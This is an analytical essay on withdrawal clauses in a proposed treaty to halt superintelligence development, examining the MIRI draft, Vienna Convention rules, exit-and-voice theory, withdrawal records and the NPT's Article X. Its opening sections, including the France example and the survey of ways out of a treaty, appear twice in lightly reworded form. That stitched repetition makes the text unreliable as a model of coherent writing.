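# Withdrawal clauses as a check on an international AI monitoring authority

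## Withdrawal clauses and the AI monitoring authority that has been proposed

A withdrawal clause is the treaty article that sets out when and how a party may lawfully leave. Treaties of unlimited duration usually have one. The clause would matter a good deal in a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes humans at every cognitive task. Researchers have drafted such a treaty, but no state has signed one. The treaty would create an international monitoring authority to track AI chips, approve the training of new models and inspect sites.

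Suppose France has joined and wants to train a French-language model for its schools. The training run is large enough to need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and the Chinese inspector refuses. France can complain, but only to a council on which the United States and China hold the only seats. It can also give notice that it will leave, and if the council fears that other states will follow, it has a reason to rein in its inspectors. But suppose instead that France has no grievance, and its engineers think they could build a superintelligence within a couple of years if nobody were watching their data centres. France would send the same letter, citing the same supreme interests, and nobody reading it could tell which motive lay behind it. The ease or difficulty of withdrawing would therefore be the same in both cases.

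No international AI monitoring authority exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full model treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Most of what follows refers to this text, called the MIRI draft. They concede that the political will for it is missing, both there and in the conference version of July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The United States and China, whose consent would have to come first, are still at an early stage of talks. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) report in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. At Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI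 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The two agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, though Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

### Ways out of a treaty

Withdrawal is the act of one party, and the treaty remains in force among the rest. If there are only two parties, one withdrawal ends it for both. That could happen to the MIRI draft early on, since MIRI's *Summary* describes a bilateral agreement that other nations join later. Suspension is milder because the state stops performing its treaty duties but remains a party. A fixed-term treaty expires for all parties on a set date, and no state has to give a reason. The parties can also end it sooner if they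 all agree, which is termination by consent.

A state that breaches the treaty is still bound by it, unlike one that has withdrawn, but the breach changes what the other parties may do in response. The distinction matters most during the notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and being released from the treaty, when every duty still applies. A state that locks out the inspectors the day after giving notice is therefore in breach.

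The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the default rules for whatever a treaty leaves open. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. It may not leave merely because the treaty has become inconvenient. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Christer Ahlström, then deputy director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats it as central to the idea of a binding agreement that legal rules, not one party's discretion, govern how it ends. A withdrawal clause fits awkwardly with that idea, but it is part of the bargain the parties struck, so using it does not violate the duty to keep agreements.

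Most arms control treaties contain a supreme-interests clause like the one in Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows a party to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Importantly, each party makes this judgment for itself.

Omitting a withdrawal clause does not necessarily prevent states from leaving. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. An AI treaty without a clause would therefore invite a dispute over what its negotiators had intended, just when a state was trying to leave. Drafters who want to rule out withdrawal should say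 so in the treaty.

Article 60 deals with another party's breach. If inspectors found a hidden cluster of chips in one country, the other parties' options would depend on how many parties the treaty had. In a two-party treaty, the other party may terminate or suspend the treaty if the breach is material, meaning that it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If there are more parties, termination requires the unanimous agreement of all the others, and a single state acting alone can only suspend. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. A state may also suspend its own duties towards everyone where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". A halt on superintelligence appears to be a clear case, because one state that cheated successfully would radically change the position of all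 the others.

States therefore have a second way out, which can be quicker than the withdrawal clause. A state that invokes a ground from the Convention must notify the other parties of its reasons and wait three months for objections, or less "in cases of special urgency" (Article 65). If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. Three months is still much shorter than a year's notice, and a state determined to race need only find, or allege, a serious violation by another party. The Convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breach instead. The MIRI draft has a procedure for disputes but no article on suspension, and I think a hostile lawyer would look for that kind of gap first.

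## Withdrawal clauses and the AI monitoring authority that has been proposed

A withdrawal clause is the treaty article that sets out when and how a party may lawfully leave. Treaties of unlimited duration usually have one. It would matter a good deal in a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes humans at every cognitive task. Researchers have drafted such a treaty, but no state has signed one. It would create an international monitoring authority to track AI chips, approve the training of new models and inspect sites.

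A member state such as France might want to train a French-language model for its schools. If the job were large enough to need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and the Chinese inspector refused, France could complain only to a council on which the United States and China hold the only seats. It could also give notice that it will leave, and if the council's members feared that other states would follow, they would have a reason to rein in their inspectors. But France might also give notice without any grievance, because its engineers think they could build a superintelligence within a couple of years if nobody were watching their data centres. The letter would cite the same supreme interests in either case, and nobody reading it could tell which motive was behind it. A clause that makes leaving easier would therefore help a state that wants to escape monitoring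 as well as one that has been treated unfairly.

No international AI monitoring authority exists, but a full treaty text does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a model agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, hereafter the MIRI draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it is missing, both there and in the July 2026 conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

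The proposed authority would first need the consent of the United States and China, which have got no further than talks. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that at Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The two agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

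### Ways out of a treaty

Withdrawal means that one party leaves a treaty, which stays in force among the rest. If there are only two parties, one withdrawal ends the treaty for both. That could happen to the MIRI draft early on, since MIRI's *Summary* describes a bilateral agreement that other nations join later. Suspension is milder, because the state stops performing its treaty duties but remains a party. A treaty with a fixed term expires for every party on a set date, and no state has to give a reason. All the parties can also agree to end it sooner, which is called termination by consent.

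A state that breaks the treaty is still bound by it, but the breach changes what the other parties may do in response. This matters most during the notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and release from the treaty, when every duty still applies. A state that locks out the inspectors the day after giving notice is therefore in breach of the treaty.

The 1969 *Vienna Convention* on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for whatever a treaty leaves open. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Inconvenience is not a ground for leaving. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Christer Ahlström, a former deputy director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues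 that an agreement is binding largely because legal rules, not one party's discretion, govern how it ends. He admits that a withdrawal clause fits awkwardly with this idea, but says the clause is also part of the bargain the parties struck, so a state that uses it does not violate the duty to keep agreements.

The usual withdrawal clause in arms control treaties is the supreme-interests clause, as in Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It lets a party leave if that party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

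A state may be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention*, a treaty with no provision on ending or leaving permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. An AI treaty without a clause would therefore invite an argument about what its negotiators had intended, just when a state was trying to leave. Drafters who want to rule out withdrawal should say so in the treaty.

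Article 60 covers material breaches by another party, such as hiding a cluster of chips from inspectors in violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may terminate or suspend it. If it has more, termination requires the unanimous agreement of all the parties except the offender, and a state acting alone can only suspend. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. A state may suspend its own duties towards every party if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". A halt on superintelligence looks like a clear example, because one party that cheated successfully would change the position of all the others.

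A state therefore has a second way out, which can be quicker than the withdrawal clause. A state that invokes a ground from the Convention must notify the other parties of its reasons and give them three months to object, or less in cases of special urgency (Article 65). If a party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, which may take a long time, but a state determined to race would only need to find, or allege, a serious violation by another party. Three months is much shorter than the year's notice in the MIRI draft. The Convention allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach, so this gap is easy to close, but the MIRI draft has only a dispute procedure and no article on suspension.

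Article 62, on changed circumstances, gives a state much less room to withdraw. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, and it must both undo an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A training method that needed a hundredth of the chips would upset any AI treaty, but the negotiators would struggle to call it unforeseen, because Scher and colleagues make their limits adjustable in expectation of this sort of progress.

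Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases a withdrawing state from further performance on the day its withdrawal takes effect, but preserves any right, obligation or legal situation created by carrying out the treaty before then. A government that hid a data centre while it was a party therefore remains responsible for that. It is much less clear whether inspectors could still examine chips that the state bought under a promise of inspection. Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so a treaty could set exit conditions, which are duties that a state must fulfil as it leaves or that continue to bind it afterwards.

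Two smaller default rules also affect the drafting. A withdrawing state must leave the whole treaty unless the text allows otherwise, so it cannot drop the inspections and keep the access to chips (Article 44). It may also take back its notice until the notice takes effect (Article 68).

### Leaving the treaty and leaving the agency

A state's commitment under a treaty can be separate from its ties to the agency that checks compliance. In the nuclear case, the NPT contains the promise not to acquire weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own statute and members. The agency applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, under agreements with particular states. Taiwan, for example, is not a party to the NPT, but IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the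 United States and the agency.

In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the inspecting body is an organ of the coalition formed by the parties, so a state that withdraws is released from its commitments and from inspection on the same day. They do want the Taiwanese arrangement for Taiwan itself, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open its sites to inspection without being a party. The same arrangement could in principle keep inspectors in a state that had withdrawn, if it had already signed a separate inspection agreement with different terms for ending it.

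### What the authority could do

The MIRI draft bases its halt on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run, the computation that sets a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They would ban any run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size in advance, and could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved in writing. The monitoring authority could request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something worrying. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. For models older than the treaty,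 the draft would ban further training runs above 10^23 operations.

The draft also covers hardware, because states could otherwise evade these limits by hiding the machines. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The number follows from the limits on training. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

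States would have 120 days after the treaty entered into force to find and declare their larger clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the authority's approval. Inside the facilities, the authority could use methods ranging from cameras and power meters to on-chip devices that would let the governing council switch the chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. It would be unusual for a state to accept such devices in its own data centres.

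Undeclared sites would be subject to challenge inspections. A party would request one, and if the council approved it, the host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. No party would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council could change that limit. The authority would also police research that makes training cheaper or chips better, partly by interviewing the researchers. One article backs this up by allowing parties to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a facility working towards superintelligence, whether or not its host state has signed.

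### Breakout time

Scher and colleagues worry throughout about breakout, an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability once it is free of inspection or evading it. Breaking the training limit is much easier. On the assumptions used above for 16 chips, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in under three hours. Nobody knows how much more it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

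Breakout time depends heavily on what a state already has when it starts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the treaty had scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give the rest of the world years to react. They decided against scrapping them because they want people to keep using today's AI and think monitoring is sufficient. To keep breakout time from shrinking, the draft allows a cap on yearly chip production. Leaving chips and factories in place also makes the withdrawal article more important. It would require a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters before leaving.

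### Who decides

The Executive Council governs the authority by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. It appoints and can recall the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the monitoring. It also sets the budget, which its members pay, so other states cannot apply pressure by withholding money. Either member can veto a decision of the technical body. If delay would be a security risk, the director-general may change the training limits or the cluster size immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

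Under the MIRI draft, amendments need only the council's consensus, so two governments could rewrite the duties of every other party. By default, under Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention*, an amendment does not bind a party that has not agreed to it. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer vetoes make the agreement quicker to adapt, and that the two states would have an outsized say in any case. Both points are fair, but neither would do much to reassure a government outside the council, such as France's.

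The same consensus rule protects the two members from the authority. A challenge inspection needs the approval of the whole council, and the draft contains no exception for a member whose own territory would be inspected, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. Under the draft, both countries are expected to use these services, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to them.

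A party without a seat on the council may recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. It may raise disputes, which the council settles, and object to particular members of an inspection team. Its only other option is to withdraw.

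## How a right to leave could restrain the authority

A government outside the Executive Council can restrain the monitoring authority by threatening to leave, but only if its departure would hurt someone who controls the inspectors. The argument that it would begins with governments giving an agency power because they cannot check each other's data centres on their own. The agency may then go further than they intended. Its inspectors might copy models they have no need to see, or block a training run to protect a company in their home country. But any government can lawfully leave, and the agency then loses that government's money and access to its territory. The agency's managers can foresee this, so they keep the inspectors in check and nobody has to leave.

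The weak steps are the later ones, in which the authority's managers must lose something they value, understand why they lost it, and have the power to correct the fault.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines what people do when a firm, party or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A right of exit can strengthen voice, because a complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave. It can also weaken voice, because people do not bother to complain when leaving is easy, and those who care most tend to leave first, so the organization loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this in the Nigerian railways, which went on running badly while trucks took their freight. The state covered the losses, so managers did not worry much about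 losing customers, and the shippers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes how Nigeria's state railways failed to improve after losing customers to trucks, because public money covered the losses and the customers most likely to complain had left. The authority in the MIRI draft could end up in the same position. Only the council's members pay, so a country outside the council, such as France, would take no money with it when it left. The governments most troubled by intrusive inspection would probably leave first, and the council would then hear fewer objections.

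In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) applied Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to international agreements. A state that breaks a treaty can still send delegates to its meetings, use its dispute procedure and nominate its nationals to the monitoring bodies. A state that leaves gives all of this up. A government that wants to reform an agency therefore does better by threatening to leave than by leaving, if the others believe the threat. Parties outside the council would have little voice to lose, so their threats should be easier to believe.

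### Why a way out attracts members

A withdrawal clause may be most useful before the treaty exists. Governments sign without knowing how the agreement will turn out, and Helfer compares the clause to an insurance policy because it gives them an easy way to leave if things go badly. More states should then be willing to join, and they may accept deeper commitments. But once the treaty is in force, states may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, put less effort into complying themselves. If drafters make leaving too hard, however, states may refuse to sign, or stay in and cheat.

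Negotiators seem to choose these clauses deliberately. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series. According to Helfer's summary in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, 60 percent had an exit clause, including almost all of the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Arms control treaties, which are one kind of security agreement, usually do have one. Most of the sample was bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with many parties. Koremenos and Nau also found that the length of notice required for withdrawal varies with the problem a treaty addresses, which suggests that negotiators think about the details too.

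A right to leave should be a strong inducement to join an AI agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views in other policy areas, and so to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. Finke also argues that governments are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Other parties should prefer an open departure to a secret violation, because notice lets them know which government to watch.

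None of this restrains an agency, however. France might sign because of the clause and then find that the council ignores its threats.

### How much protection the clause gives

*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, uses a simple model to measure how much a right to leave restrains an organization's dominant members. The organization has two blocs, a core and a weak bloc that the core can outvote. Membership is worth θ to the weak bloc. Once the organization exists, the core proposes a policy that shifts an amount x from the weak bloc to itself, and the weak bloc either accepts or leaves. If the weak bloc leaves without a legal right to do so, it loses w through damaged reputation and legal trouble. A withdrawal clause removes this loss. The weak bloc also gains γ by leaving while the others remain bound.

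Without a withdrawal clause, the weak bloc stays as long as θ − x is at least γ − w. With one, it stays as long as θ − x is at least γ. The core knows this and takes as much as it can without making the bloc leave, which is θ + w − γ without the clause and θ − γ with it.

Suppose membership of the AI treaty is worth 10 to France and the penalty for leaving unlawfully is 4. If France would gain nothing by racing, γ is 0. If it thinks it could build a superintelligence and benefit from it, γ might be 12.

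| France's protection | No temptation (γ = 0): council takes | France ends with | Strong temptation (γ = 12): council takes | France ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither veto nor clause | 14 | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Withdrawal clause | 10 | 0 | nothing, because France leaves | 12 |
| Veto | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the first case the clause does restrain the council, reducing what it can take from France by exactly what France would lose by leaving unlawfully. France ends up no worse off than if it had never joined, but the council can still take everything France joined for. A veto would protect France far better. Daßler and colleagues expect real organizations to stop short of this limit, because norms restrain the core members, who also cannot be sure how much the others will tolerate.

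The clause does worse in the second case. Without it, France would have stayed, since leaving unlawfully would bring it only 8, and its temptation to leave would already have kept the council's demands down to 2. Adding the clause removes the loss that kept France from leaving, without making the council behave better. In the model, a core facing a temptation greater than the loss from unlawful exit offers the weak bloc neither a veto nor a clause, and the weak bloc joins anyway because the core has to keep it content.

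Superintelligence is about as strong a temptation to leave a treaty as a government could face, but only if the government expects to control what it builds. A government that expects a superintelligence to kill everyone has a γ far below zero and no reason to race. States would presumably hold that belief when they signed a halt, so the withdrawal clause becomes dangerous when one of them comes to think it could keep control.

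Weak states seem to want a right to leave. Daßler and colleagues studied 264 organizations founded between 1944 and 2014. They found withdrawal clauses in 41 percent of the 94 that decide unanimously, 57 percent of the 122 that decide by majority and 77 percent of the 48 with weighted voting. They do not claim that the voting rule causes the clause, because negotiators settle both at the same time. The parties outside the Executive Council would have no vote, so this pattern suggests they would insist on a withdrawal clause, and the MIRI draft includes one.

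The model also implies that a withdrawal clause may be working even if the historical record shows no one using it. If the core foresees a departure and holds back, no one leaves or even threatens to.

### What the record of withdrawals shows

States leave treaties more often than lawyers used to assume. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. From 1975 on, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a party this way. Some withdrawals only ended a state's membership in an obsolete treaty or replaced an old treaty with its revision. The records rarely include a motive, and they omit threats to withdraw and retracted notices, which are the cases where a threat might have worked.

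The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) come closer to testing the argument in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, because they study organizations rather than treaties in general. They looked for departures in news reports, supplemented by the organizations' archives and other sources, and combined statistical tests with case studies and interviews. They count an organization if it rests on a treaty and has at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. This excludes the New START nuclear treaty and the Paris climate agreement, according to Good Authority, a political science site. An AI monitoring authority would qualify once it had three member states.

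Researchers have counted 488 exits from international organizations since 1914, including suspensions imposed by other members. Of these, 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations. An earlier version of the data, which began in 1945 and covered 493 organizations, recorded about 200 withdrawals. The rate has not risen in recent years. States tend to leave when their preferences have drifted away from those of the other members, or when their power, and with it their leverage, is declining. Nationalism and populism explain some cases but not the general pattern. About half of the states that leave come back.

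By one count, states do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave. This could mean that most threats succeed and make leaving unnecessary, but the figure would also include bluffs that everyone ignored. Individual cases are more informative. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay each other. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, especially in relation to China, and the United States withdrew its notice before the waiting period ended. Decades earlier, it had given notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention in order to change the rules on airline liability, and it withdrew that notice once it got what it wanted.

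These threats changed rules that a member disliked, and neither case involved an agency abusing its powers. The difference matters for a body whose job is to limit something. In 1959 several whaling states threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over its quotas and won concessions. Britain and Japan took back their threats, and the Netherlands, which had left, returned in 1962 after further reforms. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be granting a higher limit on training runs to a state that threatened to leave because it wanted to train larger models.

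If states left in order to escape overreach, the more powerful organizations should lose more members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested for this in several ways and found no systematic link between an organization's authority and withdrawal. Perhaps powerful agencies restrain themselves because members could leave, as the model of Daßler and colleagues suggests, or perhaps overreach seldom drives states out. The data fit both explanations, so they give the argument little support.

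There is better evidence that managers sometimes respond to the danger of members leaving. Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied reforms at the World Bank from 1944 to 2018. In normal times the Bank's concessions went to allies of its major shareholders. When it was performing badly, it made concessions to other states to head off unrest or departures. If the monitoring authority behaved like this, France would win concessions mainly when the authority was already performing badly.

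Threats to leave may not make an organization more modest, either. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organizations, finds that when threats and departures do lead to institutional change, the change often strengthens the organization.

### The International Labour Organization and UNESCO

The best evidence that withdrawal can discipline an international organization is the American departure from the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and workers jointly set labour standards. In November 1975 the United States gave the required two years' notice, complaining that communist governments controlled delegates who were supposed to speak for employers and workers, that the ILO condemned human rights abuses selectively and without due process, and that it spent its time on unrelated politics. The United States left in November 1977, and the ILO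 lost a quarter of its budget. When President Carter announced the return in February 1980, he credited the other members with strengthening the independence of employer and worker delegates, investigating abuses in a number of countries, reinforcing due process and reducing the politics.

This episode includes most of the steps in the argument. The complaints concerned how the organization behaved, it had two years to respond, it lost money it needed, and the United States returned within three years of leaving. Helfer also reads the episode as a use of exit to gain voice. But two years' notice had not been enough, and it took an actual departure to discipline the organization. Carter also had to justify going back, so his list of improvements was hardly neutral. The United States also paid a quarter of the organization's costs, which few members of any organization do.

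Withdrawal has a mixed record as a way to discipline UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The United States announced its departure in 1983 and came back in 2003. By then UNESCO had cut its budget and overhauled its hiring, and the United States acknowledged the reforms. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the United States also wanted international support for the Iraq war. The return took twenty years, and the reforms do not fully explain it. The United States left again in 2018, citing anti-Israel bias among other complaints, and returned in 2023, partly because UNESCO's management and finances had improved and partly to keep China from setting standards in its absence. In 2025 it announced a third departure, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. When a member leaves and rejoins as its presidents change, the organization has little reason to think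 that reform will keep that member in.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO), and in January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system. The list is less drastic than it sounds, because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations the United States belongs to, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Some entries, including the United Nations University, which published their paper, have no member states, so there is no membership to withdraw from. The United States is staying in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share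 of the votes.

The organizations have changed somewhat since, but it is hard to credit the withdrawals with disciplining them. The remaining members of the WHO adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, going further than the United States had wanted. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a binding agreement of such scope might have been impossible if the United States had taken part. Negotiations had begun in 2021, so the US departure did not start them, but it may have removed an obstacle to agreement. States that leave are usually outliers, so those that remain agree with each other more. An authority that lost its most critical members might therefore find it easier to expand its powers.

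The UN80 programme, an effort to reduce duplication and bureaucracy across the UN, comes closer to a concession. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas trace it partly to dissatisfaction that members had expressed by paying late, paying less and leaving some agencies. The two researchers expect its details to take time to work out. A shortage of money can force cuts even if nobody leaves, and it is unclear how much the withdrawals added to this one.

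### Whose departure would matter

France would be in a weak position to bargain. Leaving would be the only formal power it could use alone, and the council could let it go without much risk. The authority would lose its access to French data centres, but France would have to give up its large clusters before leaving, and would risk an attack if it later tried to build a superintelligence. By making a state's departure less dangerous, these provisions also reduce its bargaining power.

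A few states outside the council would have more leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need. An authority that tracks chips would work less well if it lost either government's cooperation. A group of departing states could also matter more than each would alone. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries had followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Most departures do not spread like this, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that they are more likely to when a powerful state leaves first. Organizations usually survive withdrawals. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals are generally linked to an organization's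 end, although the loss of founding members raises the risk.

The United States and China would found the authority, and either could wreck it by leaving. Neither would need to, since each could veto its decisions. The right to leave is therefore the strongest check for the two states that already have a veto. They could also use it against the other members. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities left the old trade agreement, GATT, which had special provisions for developing countries, and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept a package of obligations that favoured the Americans and Europeans. Washington and Beijing could similarly leave the AI treaty together and offer a harsher one.

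Even when the threat of withdrawal works, it serves governments and may not protect individuals. Helfer describes three Caribbean states that denounced human rights treaties in the late 1990s, after international bodies had interpreted them in a way that in effect abolished the death penalty there. Those governments used their right to leave to escape an international check, at the expense of their own prisoners. An AI researcher bullied in an interview by the monitoring authority's inspectors would likewise need a government willing to take up the complaint, and some governments would want the inspectors' notes for themselves.

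Threatening to leave is also a clumsy answer to small abuses. If an inspector leaked one laboratory's code, France would be unlikely to leave a treaty that it thought was preventing a catastrophe, and the council would know that. A government that threatens too often also loses credibility. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that other governments and market analysts may trust a state less once it has backed out of a commitment. They recommend regular reviews at which all members can raise their grievances together. Under the MIRI draft, however, a developer whose training run an inspector has refused could wait up to three years for the next review conference.

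## North Korea and the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1993, North Korea became the first state to give notice under the NPT's withdrawal clause, two weeks after the IAEA's board demanded access to two sites that the government wanted to keep closed. The North Koreans complained that the agency was biased and served the United States, while the agency suspected them of hiding plutonium. They declared themselves out of the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. A grievance or a wish to race, the two motives France might have for leaving an AI treaty, could each explain what they did.

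### The wording of Article X

The supreme-interests clause in Article X(1) gives every party the right to leave "in exercising its national sovereignty", but the extraordinary events the party cites must relate to the treaty's subject matter. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and the UN Security Council, including a statement of those events. Most of this comes word for word from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, as Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*. The drafters of the NPT added only the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons.

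The phrase about sovereignty was a compromise reached in Moscow in July 1963. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, opposed any withdrawal clause. He held that any state could already leave a treaty that threatened its supreme interests, and the Soviets feared that writing the right down would imply that it did not otherwise exist. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, needed a clause to get the test ban treaty through the Senate. According to Shaker's standard history, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), the compromise let the Americans point to a written right while the Soviets could say that the treaty merely recognized a right every state already had.

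In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, officials distinguished the power to abrogate a treaty, which a state always has, from the right to withdraw. A state has that right only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognizes an exception, or the treaty provides for withdrawal. A withdrawal clause therefore gives a government a legal way to leave but does not change its power to do so.

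The words "extraordinary events" replaced a list of grounds for withdrawal. The British and Americans had proposed that a state could leave the test ban if another party violated it, if a test by a non-party endangered the withdrawing state, or if nobody could attribute an explosion. Gromyko objected that the list pointed to possible violators, and the Soviets particularly wanted to avoid singling out China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. He offered "extraordinary circumstances" instead. Harriman replied that this could mean almost anything, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. Three days later, the Soviet text tied the circumstances to the treaty's contents, and Harriman settled the remaining differences by changing the English translation. The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records that "circumstances" became "events" and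 "contents" became "subject matter", while the Russian text stayed the same. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that both sides had wanted the flexibility.

When the NPT's negotiators took over the phrase, several governments tried unsuccessfully to change it. Egypt wanted to limit withdrawal to cases where another party broke the treaty or a third state supplied nuclear weapons to others. Brazil wanted to let states leave over events that "may arise" and "may affect" their interests, and Poland objected that a state could then leave on the basis of an arbitrary hypothesis. Nigeria asked for a right to leave if a neighbour's refusal to join upset the regional balance of power. American officials mostly cited violations by others as grounds for leaving, though Rusk also mentioned a war or the dissolution of NATO. Nielsen and Simpson found little sign that anyone had considered a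 party leaving when no other state had done anything wrong.

"Supreme interests" replaced "national security" in the British and American draft. Shaker tentatively traces the phrase to an agreement between Kennedy and Macmillan at Nassau in December 1962, under which Britain would use its nuclear forces for the Western alliance unless its own government decided that supreme national interests were at stake. The phrase sets a higher standard than "national security", but each party judges for itself whether its situation meets it. In Shaker's view, the only limits on a state withdrawing in bad faith are therefore the reactions of the other parties and the Security Council's examination of its reasons.

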